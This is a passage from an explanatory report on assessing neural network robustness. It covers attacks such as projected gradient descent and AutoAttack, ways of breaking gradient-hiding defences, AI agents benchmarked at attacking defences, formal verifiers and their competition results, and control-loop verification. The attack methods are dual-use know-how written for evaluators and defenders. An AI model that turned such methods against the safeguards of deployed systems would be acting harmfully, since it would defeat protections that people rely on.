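Someone who knows the product also has to choose the size of each disturbance, because standards such as ISO/IEC 24029-2 can describe a method for assessing robustness but can't supply that number. For example, an engineer could put the camera mount on a vibrating table and measure how far it moves. In the process that Awadid and Robert describe, if the model narrowly misses its target, the tester can reduce the disturbance until the model passes. This is a sensible way to find out how much disturbance a model can tolerate, but if the resulting figure becomes the requirement, the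 requirement is based on what the model can already do. Benchmark designers also adjust sizes to make problems neither too easy nor too hard for verifiers, so an epsilon copied from a benchmark may have little to do with any real camera.

Training for a larger epsilon usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 network with 83.54% ordinary accuracy was trained for an epsilon of 2/255. The same design trained for 8/255 gets 57.19% of unaltered images right, and 35.49% by the stricter count. Someone has to decide how many extra mistakes on unaltered images are acceptable in exchange for protection against larger disturbances.

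The specification must also define which outputs are acceptable. For an estimate of how long an aircraft part will last, this might be any value within a given range. For an object detector in the 2026 competition, at least one box must still identify the object with enough confidence, and the published description includes no requirement for how accurately the box is placed. Even for a classifier, requiring the same label may be stricter than necessary. A standard German data set has 43 kinds of road sign, so the specification for one image lists 42 wrong answers, and whoever writes it can delete any that would do no harm. Even reading a 50 limit as a 30 could do harm, because the car might slow suddenly and be hit from behind.

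## Searching for failures automatically

Once a specification exists, the easiest next step is to search for inputs that violate it. Random changes to an input seldom cause a violation, so programs called attacks use the network itself to compute changes that are more likely to cause one.

### Projected gradient descent

Training uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's scores are for an image with a known label. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient for the pixels instead, and changes the image to raise the loss.

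Goodfellow and colleagues did this in a single step. Their fast gradient sign method moves every number in the image by the full epsilon, in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and corrects its course after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the step as

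xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, L is the loss and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, in which to change each pixel value, and α is the step size. Π is the projection, which moves any pixel value outside the perturbation set back to the nearest allowed value.

Suppose epsilon is 8/255 and one of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph is 100/255, so it may range from 92/255 to 108/255. The attack starts from a random image inside the box, where this number might be 103/255. It runs the network forwards to get the loss and backwards to get the gradient. If the gradient for this number is positive, the attack raises the number by one step of 2/255, to 105/255, and moves each of the other 3,071 numbers up or down by the same amount. It then computes a new gradient, because the best direction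 may have changed. Two more upward steps would take the number to 109/255, so the projection sets it to 108/255. If the network mislabels the image after a fixed number of steps, the image is a counterexample.

Mądry and colleagues also trained networks on images altered in this way, a method called adversarial training. One of their networks labelled 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. As the search improved, the same network's accuracy fell from 56.1% under the one-step attack to 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20 steps.

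### What a search can settle

A single counterexample refutes a robustness claim. Anyone who has the network can load the altered image, check that each pixel value is within epsilon of the original, run the network once and read the label. They don't have to trust the attack program or understand how it works.

A search for a counterexample can fail because none exists or because the attack was too weak to find one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that an attacker needs only one successful attack, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A failed search is still evidence that there is no counterexample, but its strength depends on how likely the search was to find one if it existed. Failure is strong evidence if the search would have found an existing counterexample 99 times in 100, but very weak evidence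 if it would have found one only 4 times in 100.

The 45.8% is an upper limit on the network's accuracy under the worst allowed changes, since a better attack could lower it. Proofs give a lower limit, and occasionally the two limits are close. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked a handwritten-digit classifier whose makers had proved an accuracy of at least 93.32% for an epsilon of 0.3. The attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, leaving only about 64 of the 10,000 test images undecided.

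### Fixed attack suites

PGD needs a step size, a number of steps and a loss, and a bad choice of these can make a weak network look robust. Croce and Hein explain how the usual loss can fail. If a developer multiplies all of a network's scores by 1,000, its predictions stay the same, but its confidence in its label gets so close to 100% that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. Something similar happened with one published CIFAR-10 network. An attack using the usual loss only reduced its accuracy from 81.30% on unaltered images to 79.67%, while other attacks reduced it to 40.22%.

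Their suite, AutoAttack, removes these choices by running four attacks with fixed settings. Two are improved versions of PGD, which start with large steps, halve them when progress stalls and resume from the best image so far. One uses the usual loss, and the other uses the gap between the correct label's score and the highest score among the other labels, divided by another gap between scores, so multiplying all the scores by 1,000 doesn't change the loss. The third attack looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help. The suite uses up to 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 random tries on an image, and it counts the image as broken if any attack succeeds.

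Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without adapting it to any of them. For all but one, they measured lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. One network's accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to zero.

An automated attack suite such as AutoAttack is worth running on every model because it needs no expert and catches many bad evaluations. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test, not as the ultimate attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, lists both the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known accuracy, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes. The second figure is needed because other attacks sometimes do better.

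### Defences that hid the gradient

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers broke many published defences that had passed their authors' own tests. The defences had usually passed because they hid the gradient without removing the counterexamples.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of 16 levels before the network receives the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD makes no progress. But a change of 8/255 can move most pixels to the next level, and some combination of those changes may well fool the network. An attacker who knows about the rounding can keep it when running the network forwards and ignore it when computing the gradient. The rounded image looks much like the original, so this gradient is a good enough guide. If the defence instead alters each image at random, the attacker can average the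 gradient over many runs.

Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on hiding the gradient, and the new attacks broke six completely and the seventh partly. Adversarial training, which doesn't hide the gradient, held up about as well as Mądry and colleagues had claimed.

Authors then began testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past all 13 newer defences they examined, even though nearly all had undergone adaptive tests. Those tests often reused an attack that had worked on an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

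One of the 13 keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the gradient changes abruptly and gives no useful direction. The originally reported accuracy under attack was 52.4%. Croce and Hein's two versions of PGD lowered it to 39.99% and 32.34%, but Square Attack, which uses no gradient, lowered it to 20.44%. When an attack does better without the gradient than others do with it, the gradient is probably misleading.

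Defences can still look stronger than they are when they are tested against attackers who do not know about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested ways of cleaning up altered images on web-shop pages before an AI agent reads them. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the compression and 8.3% against one who did. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that defences for language models have the same weakness.

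### Automating the adaptation

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, noticed that experts build adaptive attacks from reusable parts, and wrote a program that searches for a good combination. On ten of the 24 defences they tried, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the rest it did about as well or slightly better. These results suggest that Tramèr and colleagues were too pessimistic in 2020, when they found that no single strategy worked on all 13 defences they studied and concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

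A program like this can only combine the parts it has, but an AI agent can in principle read a defence's code, work out what hides the gradient and write a new attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well agents do this. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences from researchers' published code and 24 from a self-study course, which were rewritten to be easy to analyse. The agent gets the code and 1,000 images and has to return altered images within a set epsilon of the originals. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

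In the final 2025 results, the strongest ensemble of agents broke 87% of the teaching versions but only 37% of the real ones. An earlier version of the paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), helps to explain the gap. It describes an agent that gets the defence to run, makes it possible to compute a gradient, tries the one-step attack and then extends this to PGD. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real defences at the time, the agent got 31 of the 51 running in the required form. It obtained a gradient for 22, completed the one-step attack on 13 and broke 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that version did not have.

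So the agents often failed at ordinary software work before they got to testing robustness. People have this trouble too. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) mentions that Athalye and colleagues spent five times longer rebuilding the ICLR defences than attacking them. The benchmark already excludes the worst code, because most of the defences its designers considered would not run after several hours of effort.

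The 2025 figures are a poor guide to what agents can do now. In the final results, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13%, although their scores on the teaching versions were close (79% and 75%). The benchmark's public record of runs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, stops at Claude 3.7 Sonnet and includes no model from 2026. Today's models are much better at software work, so they would probably break considerably more. *Claudini* (March 2026) reported that an AI agent working without human help had devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 earlier ones.

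Assessors also need less from an agent than the benchmark requires. An agent that lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 60% fails the benchmark, but it has found counterexamples for about a third of the images the model originally got right.

### When the report says that no attack was found

An assessor who receives such a report should ask how hard the developer searched. On a digit classifier, Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy with 40 steps from one random starting point and 89.3% with 100 steps from each of 20, so a developer who stopped at the first figure would have overstated the robustness. It helps to see results from searches of several sizes, because if accuracy is still falling as the search grows, the true figure is lower. A flat curve does not show that the search was sufficient, since Croce and Hein found that ordinary PGD often stops improving well short of the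 best attack. The one-step attack alone is far too small a search, yet *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) still makes it the main gradient-based test in a task for AI auditors.

The assessor should also ask whether the search took the defence into account. If the system compresses images, adds noise or rejects suspicious inputs, the report should explain how the attack handled each one. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of a hidden gradient, such as a one-step attack succeeding more often than a multi-step one. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that a defence can hide its gradient without showing any of the five.

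A more direct check is to plant a failure and see whether the search finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this by changing only the last layer of the network. For each test image, their program collects some altered images from well inside the perturbation set and at least one from its edge. It then trains a new last layer to give the inner images one label and the edge images another. The edge images are now adversarial examples by construction, and the developer's attack, run with its original settings, ought to find one. (SoundnessBench, a set of test problems for verifiers, uses planted counterexamples too.)

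The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed this test. In one case, the attack found a planted failure for only 4% of the images because a bug let some of the network's layers change their behaviour during the attack. With the bug fixed and 75 steps in place of 20, the attack found the planted failure every time, and the accuracy of the real defence under attack fell from the reported 60.15% to 1% or less. Another defence included a detector that rejects suspicious images, but the attack in the original evaluation ignored it. An attack that took the detector into account cut the accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

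A program can run this test on most ordinary classifiers, so an assessor could reasonably require it with every report of a failed search. Someone still has to set how hard the planted failures are to find. If they are too easy, random guessing finds them, and if they are too hard, a good attack may miss them. To check the difficulty, Zimmermann and colleagues compare the attack's score with that of a random search of similar size.

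Passing the planted test doesn't establish that the search was adequate, since two of the 13 flawed evaluations passed. In one, the planted failures were too easy to find. In the other, the attack worked, but the evaluation used it to move each image away from the label the network predicted instead of the correct label. When the network was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake, and the evaluation counted this as robustness. The planted test could not reveal this error because the modified network labels every starting image correctly, so someone had to check how the attack was used.

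## Proving robustness with a neural network verifier

Even a well-designed search for counterexamples can miss one. To prove that none exists, a verifier has to account for every input in the perturbation set. It does this by calculating a limit on the network's output that holds for the whole set. The exact limit usually takes too long to compute, so verifiers start with a rough one and improve it only where it is too loose to show whether the network is robust.

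### A proof small enough to do by hand

Take a network with one input, two hidden units and one output:

y = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5)

The input x ranges from −1 to 1, and the output y must stay below 0.6. A graph shows that y is 0 while x is negative, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1, so its maximum is 0.5 and the requirement holds. An image with 3,072 numbers has too many dimensions to graph, so a verifier has to prove the requirement holds another way.

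The crudest method, interval bound propagation, tracks the lowest and highest value that each number in the network can take. Since x lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. The second unit receives x − 0.5, which lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so its output lies between 0 and 0.5. The highest conceivable y combines the highest value of the first unit with the lowest value of the second:

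y ≤ 1 − 2 × 0 = 1

This is true, but it doesn't help, because 1 is above 0.6. The bound is loose because the method treats the two units as if they were independent. The first unit outputs 1 only when x = 1, and at that point the second outputs 0.5 rather than 0.

Linear relaxation preserves some of the connection between the units by bounding each one with a straight line in x. ReLU(x) raises y, so it needs a line above it. The tightest one runs from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 1:

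ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5

The second unit lowers y, so it needs a line below it. Any line that crosses zero at x = 0.5 will do, as long as its slope α is between 0 and 1:

ReLU(x − 0.5) ≥ α(x − 0.5)

Putting both lines into the formula for y gives

y ≤ (0.5x + 0.5) − 2α(x − 0.5) = (0.5 − 2α)x + 0.5 + α

The right-hand side is a straight line, so it is highest at one end of the range. Its highest value is 1 with α = 0, which is no better than the interval bound, and 0.9 with α = 0.1. With α = 0.25 the x cancels out, leaving 0.75. Steeper slopes make the bound worse (α = 0.5 gives 1.5, at x = −1), so 0.75 is the tightest bound this method can give.

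A real network needs a slope for every unit that might switch on or off. The verifier adjusts all the slopes by following a gradient, much as training adjusts weights. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a true bound, so a bad choice can make a proof fail but can't produce a false one.

Since 0.75 is still above 0.6, the verifier divides the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. It can split the range at x = 0, where the first unit switches on.

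When x is between −1 and 0, both units output 0, so y = 0.

When x is between 0 and 1, the first unit outputs exactly x and no longer needs a line above it. Only the second unit does:

y ≤ x − 2α(x − 0.5) = (1 − 2α)x + α

With α = 0.5 the x cancels out again, leaving y ≤ 0.5.

In both cases, y is at most 0.5, which proves that it stays below 0.6. The bound is exact because the network outputs 0.5 at x = 0.5. A verifier that used only interval bounds and kept halving the range could also prove the requirement, but it would need five splits instead of one.

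If the bound for a case is still too high, the verifier splits that case again. Once it has fixed whether each unit is on or off, the network is linear within the case, and a standard calculation called linear programming either proves the case or finds a counterexample. This is why branch and bound is complete. It can also be fast, because the verifier drops a case as soon as its bound is low enough, often long before it has fixed every unit.

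### From two units to an image classifier

For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the verifier bounds nine differences, each a wrong label's score minus the correct label's score. If all nine stay below zero throughout the perturbation set, the label can't change. The verifier works backwards from the output through the layers, replacing each unit with a linear upper or lower bound, until the bound on each difference depends only on the pixels.

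Splitting the range of x was easy with one input. For an image made of 3,072 numbers, halving each number's range once would create 2 to the power 3,072 cases, so verifiers usually split on a hidden unit instead, with one case where the unit is on and another where it is off. In the small example, the first unit was on when x was at least 0, but deep inside an image classifier, whether a unit is on depends on thousands of pixel values together. The verifier α,β-CROWN builds such conditions into its bounds with a second set of adjustable numbers, the β in its name (the α are the slopes).

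Other tools vary this method. NeuralSAT uses a technique from programs that solve logic puzzles. When it finds that a combination of on and off states is impossible, it records the combination and skips every later case that contains it. PyRAT and CORA represent the possible values at each layer with shapes called zonotopes, which, like the lines in the example, record how numbers vary together. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best tools seem to be converging on linear bounds and branch and bound, run on graphics processors.

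### Why the worst case is hard

A network with 300 ReLU units, such as one of the ACAS Xu networks, has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off states, a number with 91 digits. Branch and bound can avoid checking most of them, but nobody has found a method that is fast for every network. This is because the problem is NP-complete, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) mention in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*.

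NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, even if they are hard to find. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is in NP because anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, in that a fast method for one would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. One can show that verification is this hard by encoding a known NP-complete problem as a question about a ReLU network.

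The usual choice is 3-SAT. It consists of a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", each with up to three variables, and the task is to find out whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Give the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The example condition fails only when A and B are false and C is true, and a single hidden unit can detect this:

ReLU(c − a − b)

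The unit outputs 1 for that combination and 0 for the other seven. With one such unit per condition, the outputs sum to zero only when every condition holds.

A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so setting every input to 0.5 would make all the three-variable units output 0, whether or not the formula has a solution. To rule this out, the designer can attach a copy of the small network from the worked example to each input and require every copy to output zero. Between x = 0 and x = 1, that network outputs zero only at the two ends, so each input must be 0 or 1 and therefore represents either true or false. The verifier then finds inputs that meet all the requirements exactly when the formula has a solution.

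Kaulen and colleagues describe a competition benchmark with 50 formulas that have a solution and 50 that don't. Three verifiers settled all 100. PyRAT found a solution for each of the first 50 but could prove that none existed for only nine of the others. A verifier can stop searching once it finds a solution in one branch, but to prove that none exists it has to rule out every branch.

A complete verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly and prove that P equals NP. Nobody has ruled out such a verifier, because whether P equals NP is still open. Until October 2026 many researchers relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which the worst-case time for 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Since the translation turns a formula into a network of similar size, the hypothesis implied that complete verifiers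 also take exponential time in the worst case.

That argument no longer works, because OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-generated proof that the hypothesis is false. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that the new algorithm doesn't settle P versus NP, since its running time still grows faster than any fixed power of the number of variables.

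This doesn't by itself make large networks verifiable. A running time of 2^√n, for example, is less than exponential, but at n = 10,000 variables it still means about 10³⁰ steps. The verifier would also have to translate the network into a formula first, and reproducing all the network's arithmetic takes far more variables than the network has units. Anthropic wrote in its paper that the result has no bearing on solving formulas in practice, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026). OpenAI expects practical improvements to need "significant further research", according to The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*.

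Worst-case results are not a good guide to everyday performance, so it is more useful to look at how verifiers perform on actual networks. The MIT computer scientist Ryan Williams, quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, points out that people solve logic problems of this kind all the time. In the 2025 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions with a limit of about two minutes per question, despite the 91-digit number of combinations.

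### The 2025 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has taken place every year since 2020. Each instance consists of one network, one specification and a time limit. Related instances form a benchmark, whose time limits can total at most six hours. The organisers run all the tools on rented cloud computers of equal cost. Teams may tune their tools but must fix the settings before they see the final test sets.

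A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore gains points on average only if more than 93.75% of the guesses are right. That is strict for a competition, but a certification authority would be unlikely to accept a verifier whose proofs were wrong one time in 20, which is an error rate that would still gain points here. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. They gave no bonus for speed in 2025.

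Participants vote on the benchmarks. Those with support from at least half of them go into the regular track, which had 16 in 2025, and the other nine went into an extended track. Eight teams entered and one withdrew. These are the results for the regular track:

| Tool | Score | Instances solved | Reported as proved | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 1,493 | 1,082 |
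| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 1,382 | 1,055 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 1,074 | 1,018 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 926 | 946 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 747 | 354 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 810 | 786 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 1,122 | 317 |

The fourth column includes some results that are not proofs. SobolBox only samples inputs and searches near the most extreme outputs, so it can miss a violation. NNV has a statistical method for networks too large for its exact one. Some reported verdicts were wrong, and a few counterexamples worked on one computer but not another. NNV ranks above nnenum despite solving 495 fewer instances because every benchmark counts equally and nnenum entered only 11 of the 16.

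α,β-CROWN solved 95% of the 2,699 instances in the regular track. That includes all 1,080 instances from a single benchmark, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. Without that benchmark, its rate is 92%. Of its 124 failures, 123 were on three image benchmarks and one was on MetaRoom, the benchmark of tiny camera movements, where it solved 99 of 100 instances.

Some image benchmarks leave out the easy cases. The CIFAR-100 benchmark (photographs in 100 classes) excludes every image that a simple linear relaxation could settle. α,β-CROWN solved 129 of the 200 that remained, and would have solved a larger share of ordinary test images. An assessor can use the results to compare tools, but can't tell from them how often a verifier would succeed on a particular product.

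### What makes a network hard to verify

The extended track included two small vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and calculate how much each patch should influence the others. They have about 70,000 parameters, two or three layers and three attention heads, the parts that do this calculation. Their designers had simplified them to make verification easier. On CIFAR-10 images with an epsilon of 1/255 and a limit of 100 seconds per instance, α,β-CROWN proved 125 of 200 instances, PyRAT 83 and NeuralSAT 67. None of the three found a counterexample, so α,β-CROWN left 75 instances undecided.

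The same track included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, nearly 2,000 times as many. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 VGG-16 instances, proving robustness in 17 and finding a counterexample in the other.

Differences between the VGG-16 and transformer benchmarks make the comparison less surprising. Some of the VGG-16 specifications allow only a single pixel to change, though others cover all 150,528 input numbers. Changing a single pixel probably leaves most units firmly on or off, so the verifier has few cases to split. The rules also allow an average of up to 20 minutes per instance on a benchmark with 18 instances. The transformer benchmark lets all 3,072 input numbers change, and its designers removed the images whose robustness simple bounds could prove and those for which a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample. Transformers also multiply computed values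 by one another, and a straight line approximates a product less well than it approximates a ReLU.

The difficulty of verifying a network often depends more on how many inputs can vary than on how many parameters it has. Another benchmark has networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five of the seven tools solved all 32 instances. With two inputs, a verifier can split the input range into smaller and smaller rectangles.

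The Relusplitter benchmark shows that even the way a network is written down makes a difference. Its program rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more units that can switch. For example, a unit that is always on passes its input z through unchanged. The formula

ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z) + c

also equals z, but uses two units that switch at z = c. On 220 instances, some with the original networks and some with rewritten ones, α,β-CROWN solved 171 and PyRAT 77. A developer who wants a proof therefore has a reason to choose a network with few switching units. An assessor who gets the answer "unknown" can't conclude that the network is fragile, because the same function in another form might be easy to prove.

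### The July 2026 results

α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, against 12 other tools. The organisers presented the results in Lisbon on 24 July. The regular track had grown to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and six more benchmarks made up the extended track. A tool that used all the time allowed in the regular track would run for 132 hours. Seven of the nine benchmarks from the previous year's extended track, including the vision transformers and VGG-16, had moved to the regular one, which means that at least half of the participants now wanted them to count.

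Vibecheck, a newcomer, came second. Ladner and colleagues describe how a team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The verifier combines most of the methods in the field, including interval-style bounds, zonotopes, adjustable slopes and branch and bound. PyRAT came third and NeuralSAT fourth, so a program written largely by AI finished ahead of tools that specialists had developed over several years. Its ranking is evidence that it solves many instances, but it is harder to judge whether anyone should rely on its proofs in a certification, because a person has to be able to explain why the code is correct.

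Another newcomer, SuperSimple, is deliberately basic. It runs a PGD attack, then tries linear bounds, first with fixed slopes and then with adjustable ones. If these don't suffice, it stops without branching. It finished ninth, ahead of four other tools, partly because it entered every benchmark while none of those four entered more than 17, and partly because a bug in one of them spoiled its counterexamples. A developer without much expertise or computing power could still start with something like SuperSimple and use heavier tools only on the instances it leaves unsolved.

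Several of the organisers also work on competing tools. This is a conflict of interest, but the scoring is automatic, and the benchmarks and results are public, so others can check them.

### Training a network so that it can be verified

Ordinary training does not optimize a network to be easy to verify. Many units end up close to the point where they switch, and the bounds get wider with every layer. A developer can partly avoid this by including the bounds in training, which researchers call certified training.

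For each training image, the program computes interval bounds for the whole box around it. It then calculates the loss from the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest possible score for each of the others, instead of from the actual scores. Lowering this loss pushes the weights towards values that keep the bounds narrow. Adversarial training uses the worst image that an attack has found, which may underestimate the true worst case. Because the bounds may overestimate it, certified training often guards against failures that could never happen, which reduces the network's accuracy.

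Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers trained with recent methods of this kind. They gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds per image on 10,000 test images for each network. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. CNN-7 is a type of convolutional network, which applies the same small filter across the whole image.

| Data set and epsilon | Network | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and proved | Undecided |
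|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The standard CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues attacked classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly. Accuracy is about 10 percentage points lower for the network trained for an epsilon of 2/255 and 37 points lower for the one trained for 8/255. The comparison is rough because the networks have different designs, but the 8/255 network mislabels more than 40% of ordinary photographs, so it has few uses in a product. That error rate may be acceptable if the system can refer uncertain cases to a person or check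 them against a second sensor.

Adversarial training appears to give better results. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained for 8/255 classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, and 45.8% under attack. But a better attack could lower the second figure, whereas the first 8/255 network in the table is proved to classify at least 35.49% of the same test images correctly under any attack within 8/255. A developer has to choose between a network that is probably better and one with a lower figure that is proved.

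Of the two networks at 2/255, the wide one classifies more unaltered images correctly but is proved robust on fewer, and the verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of its images. If all of those are robust, its true robust accuracy is 74.61%, while the smaller network's can't be above 72.62%. If none of them are, the wide network is clearly less robust. The results therefore show which network is easier to prove robust, but not which one is more robust.

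More computing time might settle the question, but verification has already used a lot. Across the six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 images reached the 1,000-second time limit, which adds up to nearly 35 days of computing without an answer. Ladner and colleagues describe complete verification as a major bottleneck for further progress in certified training, because a developer gains little from a more robust network if proving its robustness takes too much computing time.

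### Networks inside control loops

Each of these proofs covers a single decision. When a network controls a moving system, its output changes the next input, and small errors can build up over time. A separate annual competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for such systems. In 2026 participants ran four tools on 12 benchmarks, including a car, a quadrotor, several pendulums and a spacecraft.

The tools calculate a reachable set, which contains every state the system could be in at a given time. They start with a box of possible initial states and bound the controller's output over the whole box. From these bounds they calculate the set of states the system could be in when the controller next acts, then repeat the process from that set. If the sets never include an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period covered. The sets have to be slightly too large to be sure of including every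 reachable state, and this excess carries over into the next step.

In one benchmark, a network controls a car that follows another car, which suddenly brakes. The network must keep a safe distance for the next five seconds. It acts ten times a second, so the proof covers 50 steps. All four tools completed the proof, and the slowest took 3.2 seconds.

A benchmark in which a cart balances a pole is much harder. The controller acts 50 times a second over a ten-second period, so the excess has 500 steps in which to grow. The only reported proof is CORA's, and it shrinks the range of each of the four state variables to 40% of the required size. It therefore covers less than 3% of the initial states by volume. Sasaki and colleagues mark the entry with a tick and an asterisk, and a reader who missed the asterisk would think CORA had proved the original specification.

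Branching also helps here. For a quadrotor that has to reach a certain height and stay there, CROWN-Reach, a relative of α,β-CROWN, divided the initial states into 1,024 boxes and proved the requirement in 58 minutes, while CORA took 33 seconds. JuliaReach could prove it only for a box with sides a hundredth as long. No tool solved the spacecraft benchmark, in which the speed limit depends on the distance to the docking target. Simulations suggest that the controller keeps to the limit, but the calculated sets grow too large to confirm it.

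Disproving a requirement also takes more care than it does for a single decision. A simulation only approximates continuous motion, so a simulated crash might come from rounding. When CORA finds a violation in a simulation, it recalculates that run with reachable sets to confirm that the violation is real. For a model of a flying aeroplane, three tools took between two and seven seconds to find violations.

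Training for verifiability makes these systems easier to verify. In one benchmark, a robot has to drive around an obstacle to a goal, using a controller trained either in the ordinary way or on whole sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the set-trained one. CROWN-Reach took 135 and 22 seconds, respectively, and JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained controller.

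The controllers are small, with at most about a thousand units, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. None processes camera images. The benchmarks and almost all the verdicts were the same as in 2025. The main progress was in speed. JuliaReach now takes 14 minutes instead of 40 for one of the pendulums.

A proof about a control loop also depends on how the analyst models everything outside the network. The tool immrax models the controller as reacting continuously, whereas in the benchmarks it acts at fixed intervals. For the single pendulum, immrax found a violation where the other three tools found a proof. Both results can be correct because they are about different systems, so an assessor would need to know which system matches the hardware.

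Assumptions about people can also change the verdict. In the VerticalCAS benchmark, networks related to those of ACAS Xu advise a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot can choose how sharply to follow most of the advice. The specification requires the aircraft to stay safe whatever the pilot chooses. Some tools can't handle all the choices together, so the benchmark also allows them to assume either a middling response or the worst one. In one scenario, the aircraft is descending at 22.5 feet per second towards an intruder about 130 feet below. CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved that the two aircraft stay apart with the middling response, but found a near mid-air collision with the worst one.

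## Statistical guarantees from sampling

A verifier needs the network's weights and can only finish on networks of manageable size. Assessors often work with models that fail one or both conditions, because modern image models can have hundreds of millions of parameters and many suppliers let customers run a model without seeing its weights. An assessor can still run such a model on many randomly sampled inputs and calculate an upper limit on how often it fails. Random sampling can also support a guarantee against deliberate attacks, but only if the developer changes how the model reaches its decisions.

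### What a clean test record is worth

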